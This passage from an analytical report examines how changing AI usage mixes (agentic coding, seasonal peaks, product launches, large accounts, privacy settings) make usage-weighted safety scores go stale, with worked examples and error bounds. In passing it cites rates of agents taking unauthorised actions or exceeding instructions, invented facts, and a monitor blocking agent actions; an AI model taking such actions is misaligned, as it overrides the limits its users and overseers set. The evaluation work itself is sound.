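None of these datasets shows where people go when they stop using a product. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude, so its experienced users may be the people Claude worked well for.

Users leaving a product can also look like a change in habits. Suppose a product has 500 programmers who only code and 500 other people who never do, all sending the same number of messages. If 200 of the programmers switch to a competitor, coding drops from 50% of messages to 37.5%, though nobody has changed what they ask AI to do. Comparing cohorts by when users joined would not catch this, because the drop would appear as a change within a cohort.

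Knowing the reason for the drop would help predict future use, because the programmers could return when a better model comes out. Those who opened new accounts would look like new users, since the logs identify accounts rather than people.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by following a fixed set of accounts and publishing what the accounts that became inactive had been used for. This seems feasible because Chatterji and colleagues, for part of their study, drew 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users over more than a year. Someone would still have to ask the users who left whether they had given up on AI or switched to another provider.

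## The growth of coding and agentic use

Coding shrank as a share of both ChatGPT and Claude.ai use in 2025, as much of the work moved to tools in which a model can edit files and run programs for minutes or hours between instructions. This shift affects a safety score more than most changes in usage do, because a model may misbehave much more often when it handles a request as an agent than when it handles the same request in chat.

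### From single replies to long tasks

Models and products changed together. Aubakirova and colleagues date the turning point to 5 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Such models handled almost none of the tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 and more than half by November. Better reasoning makes long tasks possible, but chat users still have to paste in files and run the resulting programs themselves. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code do that work for them. In 2025, many of the most sophisticated agents still worked in a single conversation thread. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, some systems of several agents ran for hours on their own.

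Most agentic work is far shorter than that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports how long Claude Code works before it stops, a period called a turn. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. An evaluator who tested only typical turns would have missed this growth, even though the longest turns give a model the most chances to exceed its instructions.

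OpenRouter's records put numbers on the wider change.

| Measure on OpenRouter | Start | November 2025 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | about 11% (early 2025) | over 50% | share of tokens |
| Reasoning models | close to 0% (early 2025) | over 50% | share of tokens |
| Average prompt | about 1,500 (early 2024) | over 6,000 | tokens per request |
| Average reply | about 150 (early 2024) | about 400 | tokens per request |

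Tool use also rose. Aubakirova and colleagues measured it as the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool, which excludes requests that only made a tool available. Programming accounts for most of the growth in prompt length. Coding requests routinely contain more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories have stayed fairly short.

The most striking change is the rise in programming from 11% to over 50%, but its starting point is uncertain. OpenRouter's topic labels became consistent only in May 2025, so the 11% either dates from that spring or is based on less reliable labels.

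Counting tokens also exaggerates how common programming is. Programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, so half of all tokens corresponds to only about 20–25% of requests. Part of the rise must have come from coding prompts getting longer. But even if coding prompts were no longer than others at the start, programming would have grown from 11% of requests to at least 20%.

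On ChatGPT, by contrast, Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of consumer messages were about programming. OpenRouter's 50% is about twelve times as high, but the difference is closer to fivefold when measured in requests. The gap would shrink further if OpenRouter's figures counted what users typed, since a coding agent can send many requests for each instruction it receives. The rest is probably because OpenRouter mainly attracts people who build software with AI models, while the ChatGPT study covered consumers.

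Neither figure can serve as the coding weight for AI in general. OpenRouter's overall mix would not even suit every model on OpenRouter. Among models that anyone can download, roleplay made up about 52% of tokens and programming only 15–20%. Applying the platform-wide coding weight to these models would give coding more than twice its share of their use, and would give too little weight to roleplay, where the safety problems are quite different.

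### Coding leaves the chat app

Anthropic's data offer the clearest view of coding moving between products, because the company publishes figures for both its chat app, Claude.ai, and its API, whose traffic includes Claude Code. The figures group coding with other computer and mathematical tasks. These tasks fell from a peak of 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Their share in the API rose from 44% in August to 46% in November.

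Coding's share of chat conversations can fall while people do more coding overall. Suppose a chat app handles 1,000 conversations, 400 of them about coding. Programmers then move 150 of those to a new coding agent and start another 300 jobs there.

| | Coding | All use | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, before | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Chat app, after | 250 | 850 | 29% |
| Coding agent, after | 450 | 450 | 100% |
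| Both products, after | 700 | 1,300 | 54% |

A developer with data from only the chat app would lower the coding weight from 40% to 29%, but the weight should rise to 54% for the two products together.

The February 2026 data support the same account, but the Claude.ai figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Anthropic reported that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. A relative rise of 14% would take the API share from 44% to about 50%, which fits. Anthropic put Claude.ai's February share at 35%. An 18% fall to that level implies an August share of about 43%, which is above the 40% that Anthropic had called the peak. Claude.ai's coding share also rose slightly between the two most recent samples, November and February.

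The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size, especially since some of the apparent growth in coding on the API could come from Claude Code splitting jobs into separate calls.

Evaluators can avoid the worst errors by counting coding in chat and coding with agents as separate categories, provided that one sample covers both products. A request that moves from chat to an agent then changes category, and the evaluator can apply the rate measured for agents.

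### The same task with less supervision

People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, even when they ask for the same kind of output. For the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites and games score high because there are many acceptable ways to make them.

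Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. They scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points. About two thirds of the overall difference, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Blog posts, for example, take far fewer prompts in Claude Code. The remaining third came from Claude Code producing a different mix of outputs.

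A better model does not explain all of the 0.37-point gap between Claude Code and the combined group of chat and Cowork. Claude Code used Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. But among conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This is fairly good evidence that the product itself changes how people work, although people who like to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code. If so, a cautious user who switched would delegate less than the average Claude Code user. The gap between Claude Code and chat alone is probably wider than 0.37, because Anthropic pooled chat with Cowork, which is itself an agent.

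An evaluator who classifies traffic only by task will miss most of a change like this. In the running example, agentic use made up 5% of turns and had a rate of 400 per 100,000, compared with 10 in chat. Suppose all the agentic turns are coding, and coding is 20% of turns in both periods, but some of it moves from chat to an agent between them.

| Share of all turns | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
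| Coding in chat | 15% | 10% |
| Coding with an agent | 5% | 10% |
| Everything else, in chat | 80% | 80% |
| Rate for coding as a whole | 107.5 | 205 |
| Weighted rate | 29.5 | 49 |

Coding accounts for 20% of the task labels both times, so a check for drift in the weights would find none, although the weighted rate has risen by two thirds. An evaluator who reused the old coding rate of 107.5 would still report a weighted rate of 29.5, even after recounting the topics every week.

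Splitting each task by surface would show the shift in this example, but not an increase in delegation within the same surface. Evaluators should therefore also record how the work proceeds, for example by counting the actions the model takes per instruction. Developers already log tool calls and can count them without reading conversations. A classifier's rating of autonomy captures more but is harder to interpret, since the difference between 1 and 2 may not be the same as the difference between 4 and 5.

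### What people do with coding agents

The work people do with coding agents has changed faster than the mix of topics on ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic checked the labels against automatic records of code changes, which showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

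| Kind of work in Claude Code | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

At least 17 percentage points of agentic use shifted between kinds of work in six months, while ChatGPT's topics took more than two years to shift 22 points. The comparison is rough because the two classifications differ, but it suggests that weights for agentic work go out of date about three times as fast as weights for ChatGPT use.

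The growth in operating software is probably the most important of these changes for safety. It includes deploying programs, changing configurations and monitoring systems, where a mistake can affect a service that people are already using. If the rate of unauthorised actions were ten times as high there as in other sessions, the increase in its share from 14% to 21% would raise the average rate across all Claude Code sessions by about 28%, even if the model did not change. Nobody has published the actual ratio, and an evaluator could measure it only by treating operating software as a separate category.

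The work may also be getting harder. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% over the period. The estimates are coarse, and Anthropic uses them only to compare tasks. They rose within most kinds of work, including by about 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing it. Jobs in a "fixing code" category would therefore have been more valuable on average in April than in October, and the category's October failure rate might no longer apply.

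A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts from the user, and Claude takes around ten actions in response to each, sometimes more than a hundred. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude takes about 16 actions per prompt when it also does most of the planning, compared with eight when the user keeps control of the execution. A test that stopped after one or two tool calls would therefore resemble very little of what happens in Claude Code.

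Many people who use coding agents are not programmers. Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of the sessions, and the fastest-growing groups outside software were management, sales and law. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that non-technical employees at Anthropic went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, presumably per person. One sales representative built a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three to four hours.

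OpenAI's figures on Codex suggest the same thing less directly. Codex produces 85% of the average OpenAI worker's output tokens. If that figure is a mean across all staff, fewer than 15% of them don't use Codex at all, so many of the Codex users at OpenAI are not developers, unless almost everyone there is one.

It is unclear whether these newcomers make agentic use riskier. In the Claude Code study, sessions by people who seemed new to a task involved about five actions per prompt, while those by experts involved twelve. More novices could therefore shorten the average chain of actions. But Anthropic rated expertise in the task rather than in programming, so a lawyer automating a contract review might count as an expert and a software engineer learning a new language as a beginner. Occupation also made little difference to results. Among sessions that produced code, Anthropic could verify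 success, for example through passing tests, in 34% of those by people in software jobs and 29% of those by everyone else.

The study covers only sessions in which a person took part. Companies also run Claude Code from other programs with nobody present, and Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. This use is presumably the most autonomous, so weights based on the 400,000 sessions would leave out the agentic use that evaluators most need to know about.

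Agents were still rare outside software in early 2026. The Decoder reports that software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API. Agent use could still grow a lot in fields where evaluators have few tests.

### Use inside the AI companies

The fastest changes on record occurred among the AI companies' own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Among research staff, the ratio reached 19 to 1. Agents' hours first exceeded human hours in March, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which also counted agents running without an employee's direction. Since all agents together worked fewer hours than people in February, the hours of employee-directed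 agents must have grown at least sixfold relative to human hours in half a year.

These hours are a poor measure of how long individual tasks take. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and added up the running time of every agent and any helper agents it started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Someone who keeps six agents busy through the working week would reach a ratio of 6 to 1 even if each task took only a few minutes. An evaluator could not use the ratio as a weight, but could use it as an indication of how quickly a sample of internal traffic goes out of date.

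Business Today reports that "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A classification written a year earlier might well have had no category for it.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of several figures AI companies should publish. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says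 Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. By either account, the share grew by about 25 percentage points within six months. Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages, so it describes shares of work rather than of turns.

Growth on this scale can make rare events numerous. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to more than 21,000 blocked actions that month. Some of these were probably harmless, since the monitor can block actions by mistake.

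OpenAI's research staff went through a similar change a few months later. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), their agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked before June 2026, but for 3.1 times as many by mid-August. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. Planning research remained a tiny part of their output.

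This matters for safety forecasts because OpenAI tests new models on coding tasks from its own staff. A sample collected in the spring would have missed most of the agent work that OpenAI's researchers were doing by August, and would have included less technical help and experiment monitoring.

But staff at AI companies are a poor guide to other users. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In June, hardly any of OpenAI's individual users were using Codex. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be an early indicator of what will happen elsewhere. That seems plausible for the direction of change, but most companies would probably change more slowly and with a different mix of tasks.

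### A trend that reversed

At least one measure of delegation has risen and then fallen. Anthropic sorts conversations into automated use, in which Claude completes a task with little input from the user, and augmented use, in which the user works on a task with Claude or tries to learn something. In January 2025, Anthropic classified 41% of Claude.ai conversations as automated and 56% as augmented. In August, about 49% were automated and 47% augmented. In November, 45% were automated and 52% augmented.

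The swing was widest for "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude finishes it with minimal discussion. They made up 27% of conversations in January, 39% in August and 32% in November. A straight line through the January and August figures would have predicted about 44% for November, 12 points too high. Using the August figure as the prediction would have been 7 points too high, and using the older January figure would have been 5 points too low.

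Three samples are too few to establish why the share fell. Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and memory between conversations, encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. The August sample may also have been unusual, since it covered only about a week. Programmers moving their most automated work to Claude Code would also have lowered the share on Claude.ai, but that can be only part of the explanation, because augmented use grew across many kinds of task. Anthropic thought that the underlying trend was still toward automation and that the August figure had overstated its speed.

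In the next sample, from February 2026, Anthropic found that augmented use had risen slightly again on Claude.ai and that automated use had dropped sharply in the API. People were not necessarily delegating less to Claude overall, because they may also have been moving from the chat app to the API, where more of the use is automated.

Suppose automated use falls from 45% to 43% in the chat app and from 75% to 73% in the API, while the chat app's share of all traffic drops from 70% to 50%. Automated use across both products then rises from 54% to 58%. Anthropic's figures are compatible with either a rise like this or an overall decline. An evaluator would need to know how much traffic each product had in both periods to tell which occurred.

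## Calendar cycles, product launches and large accounts

When a share of usage differs between two samples, the change may be a trend, a step, a cycle or a spike. In a trend, the share keeps moving in one direction, as agentic use mostly has. In a step, it jumps to a new level and stays there, often because of a product launch or a new access rule. In a cycle, it moves away and returns on a schedule, such as every weekend or every summer. In a spike, it jumps and soon falls back, without a regular schedule.

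Someone who samples a single week can't tell whether they have caught a trend, a step, a cycle or a spike. The invented figures below show the agentic share of turns in each case, assuming equal traffic every week. In the trend, the share rose evenly from 5% to 10% over the past year. In the step, it went from 5% to 10% two weeks ago. In the cycle, it is 5% except during a two-week annual holiday, when it falls to 2%, and this year's holiday has just ended. In the spike, it was 5% until last week, when it reached 15%.

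| Shape | Latest week | Latest four weeks | Latest year | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 10.0% | 9.9% | 7.5% | 10.2% |
| Step | 10.0% | 7.5% | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| Cycle | 2.0% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Spike | 15.0% | 7.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

The latest week is the best predictor of the next four weeks for the trend and the step, and the worst for the cycle and the spike. With the earlier rates of 10 per 100,000 turns in chat and 400 per 100,000 in agentic use, an evaluator who took weights from the week of the spike would report a weighted rate of 68.5 per 100,000 turns instead of 29.5.

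The step and the spike have the same four-week and yearly averages, but agentic use over the next four weeks will be twice as high after the step. An evaluator therefore needs the weekly figures as well as their average, and should preferably know what caused the jump.

### Weekdays, tax deadlines and school terms

Earlier editions of Anthropic's index used seven-day samples, which include each day of the week once. Personal use rises on weekends, so sampling only part of the week would distort the weights. A Monday-to-Friday sample would put personal use about 4 points below the whole-week average, and a weekend sample about 10 points above it.

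Anthropic found that at weekends people turn from business correspondence and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice, especially in high-income countries. The mix of coding tasks also changes, which a single weight for coding would not reflect. In Claude Code, backend architecture, API debugging and data storage lose the most share at weekends, while AI agent design, quantitative trading and games gain the most.

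Use also varies by the hour. People tend to ask for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. and for news at about 7 a.m., and recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as they are on average. Work requests made at night or at weekends lean toward higher-paid occupations, even when Anthropic leaves out computing jobs. An evaluator who sampled at the same hour every day would get the wrong mix even after a full year, so the sample should cover all hours of the day.

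A seven-day sample still falls in a single season. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A sample of that week would have given tax three times its May weight even if the other five days had been like May. In a full-year sample, those two days would raise the weight by only about 4%.

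A yearly average is right for a score meant to describe the whole year, but it would be a poor forecast for April, when far more people rely on a model's tax advice. For an April forecast, data from the same weeks of the previous year are probably a better guide than data from the latest month, though they miss any trend since then. Anthropic's newer daily samples must cover at least two years before anyone can check whether a seasonal pattern repeats.

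School terms disturb the mix more, as in Claude's February sample, because coursework is so much of the traffic. Demand also varies within a term, so avoiding holidays would not fully solve the problem. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that computer science students asked a course assistant more questions as the semester went on, with peaks before midterm and final exams and a dip during the autumn break. Students in an operating systems course hardly used it for most of the semester, but their question count peaked at over 600 before exams.

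That assistant was busiest between 6 p.m. and 1 a.m. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that use of Syntea, another study assistant, peaked around 11 a.m. and was highest on Tuesdays and lowest on Sundays. Evaluators should therefore be wary of applying one product's daily pattern to another. Both studies cover only tools made for students, so they don't show how much coursework's share of a general chatbot's use changes over a year.

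Researchers can measure a trend without a full year of data by comparing the same week in two different years, as Chatterji and colleagues did with late June. Most of the seasonal effect then cancels out.

### The launch of ChatGPT Work

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a person's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users, the same figure that OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) had given on 2 June.

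According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), the count then reached 6 million on 12 July, roughly 8 million by the middle of the month and 10 million by 21 July. All three figures come from OpenAI, and Bloomberg first reported the last one. The count rose by 4 million in those nine days, after taking about six weeks to go from 5 million to 6 million.

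Part of the jump comes from a change in what OpenAI counted. The figures up to launch are for Codex alone, while the 10 million covers Codex and ChatGPT Work together. OpenAI also merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on launch day and made it available on every plan, including the free one, so some of the new users may only have tried out a tool that had just become available to them.

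By 29 September the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina, so some of the early users had stayed or new ones had kept arriving. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*, and 1.2 billion in late September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Users of the two agents therefore rose from about 1.1% of the total to 2.9% in ten weeks.

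Earlier growth had also come partly in steps. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled, to over 1.6 million, since a new model came out in early February. An evaluator who looks at only one figure per quarter could easily mistake growth from several launches for a smooth trend.

User counts understate the July jump in agent use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 14 July that use of its agents had grown 2.5 times in a week, according to 董's article *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The number of users had grown by about 60% at most, so average use per person must have risen by at least half. If the 2.5-fold rise applies to turns, agentic turns were 5% of the total before, and the number of chat turns stayed the same, then agentic turns would now be 12.5 / 107.5 = 11.6% of the total,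 and the weighted rate would rise from 29.5 to about 55 per 100,000.

A window that includes a launch averages the old and new mixes and describes neither accurately. The first few days after a launch are also a poor sample. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work was released first to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and only later to Plus and Business, so the earliest traffic would overrepresent people on expensive or institutional plans. OpenAI was also resetting usage limits, which encourages heavy use for a while.

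董 reports that traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice its previous peak. OpenAI then changed the product itself, cutting the amount of text the model could take into account at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had caused unexpected charges. The smaller limit could affect how an agent behaves on long tasks, so it might change the rates as well as the weights.

A better window would start once all plans have access and the limits have settled. An evaluator who needs a score sooner could calculate it twice, once with weights from before the launch and once with weights from the first week after it, and report both.

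A competitor's launch can also shift the mix. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for one of its models. A sample of Claude traffic from that week might contain more coding for reasons unrelated to a new Claude model.

### Prices, access rules and privacy settings

Some product changes come with dates that evaluators can plan around. In December 2026 OpenAI opened dots, its always-on agents, to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and to Pro and some business subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Usage limits are temporarily higher, and Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for dots until 13 January 2027. Some of the use in a December sample may disappear when these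 offers end, so it would make sense to sample again in late January or February.

Free access can bring in a different kind of user. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, programming made up the great majority of tokens for xAI's models on OpenRouter, often more than 80%. In late November 2025, the shares for technology, roleplay and academic topics grew noticeably, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free.

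Ordinary price differences seem to matter much less. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price is associated with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. This is weak evidence about price cuts because it compares different models rather than the same model before and after a cut.

Privacy settings are harder to deal with because they can change the sample even when use stays the same. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September developer conference, the company announced Private Intelligence, which allows safety checks without storing content. Conversations that OpenAI does not store cannot be sampled later.

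Suppose 40% of agentic turns and 5% of chat turns move to such a setting. Agentic use's share of available turns would fall from 5% to 3.2%, and the estimated weighted rate would fall from 29.5 to 22.5 per 100,000, even though nobody had changed what they do.

Where a product stores its records can have the same effect. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT Work threads started in the desktop app stay on that computer, while those started on the web or a phone run in the cloud. A researcher who sampled only conversations saved in the cloud would miss the desktop threads, in which the agent can also change local files.

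A longer sampling window cannot fix this. A developer could instead compare the sample with records that contain no text, such as counts of tool calls across all traffic. If tool use holds steady overall but falls in the sample, the sample has probably changed rather than actual use. The developer could then give the remaining agentic conversations more weight to compensate, though it would have to assume that they resemble the missing ones.

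### One large account

In May 2025, tool use on OpenRouter jumped and then fell back. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the jump to "one sizable account" but do not give its size. Apart from that spike, tool use rose steadily over the year.

The account need not have been enormous. Suppose 10% of a platform's tokens come from requests that end in a tool call, and a new customer increases total tokens by 5%, all from such requests. The share rises to 15 / 105 = 14.3%, so a customer with less than 5% of all tokens has increased the measured share of tool use by more than 40% in relative terms.

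This problem is much worse when counting tokens than when counting users, because one account among a million can produce any fraction of the tokens. Agentic requests are also long. In a monthly report on AI traffic posted on the website Host Hunters, just under a quarter of requests ended in a tool call, but they accounted for well over half of all tokens. On average, each of these requests used more than three times as many tokens as a request without a tool call.

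A larger sample does not help, because a bigger random draw from the same week contains the same proportion of the large account. What matters is how concentrated the traffic is. Let s_i be account i's share of all tokens. If each account independently has probability p of being entirely agentic and is otherwise entirely chat, the standard deviation of the total agentic share is

√( p (1 − p) Σ s_i² )

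With p = 5% and 100,000 accounts of equal size, this comes to about 0.07 percentage points. If one account has 20% of the tokens and the rest are spread thinly over many accounts, the figure rises to about 4.4 points, nearly as large as the 5% share itself. Real accounts mix both kinds of use, so the true figure would be lower, but one customer's decision could still change the mix more than everything else that happened that month.

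Aubakirova and colleagues added up usage by week partly to reduce distortion from short spikes. Weekly totals smooth out a burst of a few hours, but the May spike was still visible in them. A window of several months would dilute it further, but it would also be slower to show trends and steps.

Another option is to take the median of the weekly shares. For the spike in the table at the start, the median of the latest four weeks is 5%, which is correct, while the mean is 7.5%. For the step, however, the median is also 7.5%, which is too low.

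Developers can also limit how much any one account contributes to the sample, or calculate the weights with and without the largest accounts. They should publish both sets of weights, since the largest accounts' use is real and so is any harm their agents cause. If the two sets give similar scores, it hardly matters which one an evaluator uses.

In the first week after a large customer arrives, the totals alone don't show whether the increase in use is temporary or lasting. If the increase is temporary and ends in June, the drop could look like students leaving for the summer. The developer, however, knows which accounts grew or shrank and can ask a large customer whether it plans to stay.

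## How a shift in usage changes a weighted score

To calculate how much a shift in usage has changed a weighted score, an evaluator needs the change in each category's share of usage and the rate of the behaviour within that category.

### The staleness error

Let w_k,old and w_k,new be the usage weights of category k in an earlier and a later period. Let r_k be the rate of the behaviour in that category, and assume for now that it stays the same. An evaluator with old weights reports Σ w_k,old r_k, but the rate in current use is Σ w_k,new r_k. The difference is the staleness error:

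Σ w_k,new r_k − Σ w_k,old r_k = Σ (w_k,new − w_k,old) r_k

If it is positive, the old score is too low.

Write Δw_k for the change in a category's weight. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the changes add up to 0, and subtracting the same number c from every rate makes no difference:

Σ Δw_k (r_k − c) = Σ Δw_k r_k − c Σ Δw_k = Σ Δw_k r_k

The error therefore depends only on how the rates differ from each other. If c is the unweighted average of the rates, a category with an above-average rate raises the score when its share of usage grows, and a category with a below-average rate lowers it. If all the rates are equal, every r_k − c is zero, and the score stays the same however much usage shifts.

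In the running example, suppose agentic use rises from 5% to 20% of turns. The table compares the original behaviour with a second one, inventing facts, whose hypothetical rates are nearly the same in both kinds of use. All figures are per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | Rate in chat | Rate in agentic use | Score at 5% agentic | Score at 20% agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 400 | 29.5 | 88 |
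| Invented facts | 900 | 1,000 | 905 | 920 |

The first score triples and the second rises by less than 2%, although the traffic is the same. Calling a set of weights out of date therefore makes little sense without saying for which behaviour. Developers often track many behaviours (Williams and colleagues tracked 20), and they should calculate the staleness error separately for each.

### A limit on the error

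An evaluator may know roughly how far the mix has moved without having good rates for every category. Total variation distance measures the size of the move. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define it for a list of categories as half the sum of the absolute changes:

d = ½ Σ |Δw_k|

We halve the sum because when one category gains a point of share, another loses it, and the plain sum would count that point twice. In the running example, d = ½ (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the traffic has in effect moved between categories.

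The staleness error can't be larger than d times the gap between the highest and lowest category rates. To see why, separate the categories that grew from those that shrank. The growing categories gained d in total and the shrinking ones lost d. The gains add at most d × r_max to the score, which happens if all of them go to the category with the highest rate. The losses remove at least d × r_min, which happens if all of them come from the category with the lowest. So

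error ≤ d × r_max − d × r_min = d (r_max − r_min)

Swapping the two groups gives the same limit for a fall in the score.

With only two categories, the error always equals this limit. Here it is 0.15 × 390 = 58.5, the rise from 29.5 to 88. With more categories, the error is usually smaller because some of the growth is in categories with intermediate rates.

*Data Assimilation* (2015), a mathematics textbook, has a more general version, which limits the error to 2d times the largest absolute value of the quantity being averaged. Applied directly, this formula gives 2 × 0.15 × 400 = 120, about twice as much as necessary. But an evaluator can first subtract the midpoint of the two rates, 205, from both, which reduces the largest absolute value to 195 and the limit to 58.5.

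The limit is useful for real data where nobody has published the rates. ChatGPT's topic shares moved by 21.6 points between July 2024 and September 2026 (d = 0.216), more than in the running example. If the rates of some behaviour in all six topic groups were between 10 and 60 per 100,000, the shift could have changed its weighted rate by at most 0.216 × 50 = 10.8 per 100,000. The smaller shift toward agentic use changes the score by more than five times that maximum, because the gap between the rates is much wider.

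Both d and the limit depend on how usage is classified, since merging categories can lower d but never raise it. In the earlier example, where some coding moved from chat to an agent, d is 0.05 and the limit is 19.5 per 100,000, which equals the actual rise. If chat and agent coding were a single category, d would be 0 and the move would appear as a change in that category's rate.

### Why distance alone is not enough

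Banks have a similar problem when they check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit-scoring model. The most widely used measure is the population stability index, or PSI. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give its formula, which in the notation used here is

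PSI = Σ (w_k,new − w_k,old) ln (w_k,new / w_k,old)

By a customary rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. In the running example,

PSI = 0.15 × ln (0.20 / 0.05) − 0.15 × ln (0.80 / 0.95) ≈ 0.208 + 0.026 ≈ 0.23

An evaluator who followed the rule would call this change small, even though the rate of the original behaviour has tripled. The PSI is the same for invented facts, where "small" is a fair description. No set of thresholds could be right for both behaviours, because the PSI formula doesn't include their rates.

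ChatGPT's topic shares have a PSI of about 0.34 over the same two years, which counts as substantial. If the rates were between 10 and 60, as above, the rule would rank the two shifts in the wrong order.

du Pisanie and colleagues produced a similar reversal with simulated loan customers. In one simulation, they changed two characteristics so that the effects on risk roughly cancelled. The PSI for one of these, the number of credit cards with other providers, was 0.20, but the average estimated risk of default barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%. In another, they shifted six characteristics by about 5 percentage points each, four toward higher risk and two toward lower. Every finite PSI was below 0.03, yet average risk rose to 10.67%. Some of this was chance, since average risk also went from 9.92% to 10.08% in a run where they changed nothing. But the rise to 10.67% is well beyond that, and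 the PSI gave no warning of it. As du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge, none of the measures they reviewed shows the effect of a shift on the outcome.

The PSI also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period and not in the other. In the simulations, this happened to a characteristic whose distribution had not changed, because a few customers fell into a previously empty bracket for very large debts. A list of AI uses would often have this problem, since a single conversation of a new kind would cause it. Total variation distance stays finite, and a new use with 0.1% of traffic adds at most 0.001 to it.

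Significance tests have a different weakness, which is that their results depend heavily on sample size. They estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. With 100,000 customers in each period, du Pisanie and colleagues found that a move from 50% to 50.5% was highly significant (p = 0.15%). OpenAI used samples of that size for its monthly statistics. With two such samples, a rise in agentic use from 5% to 5.3% would also be significant, but it would raise the weighted rate only from 29.5 to about 30.7. With 20 turns from each period, a rise from one agentic turn to four would not be significant, even though a real shift of that size would triple the weighted rate.

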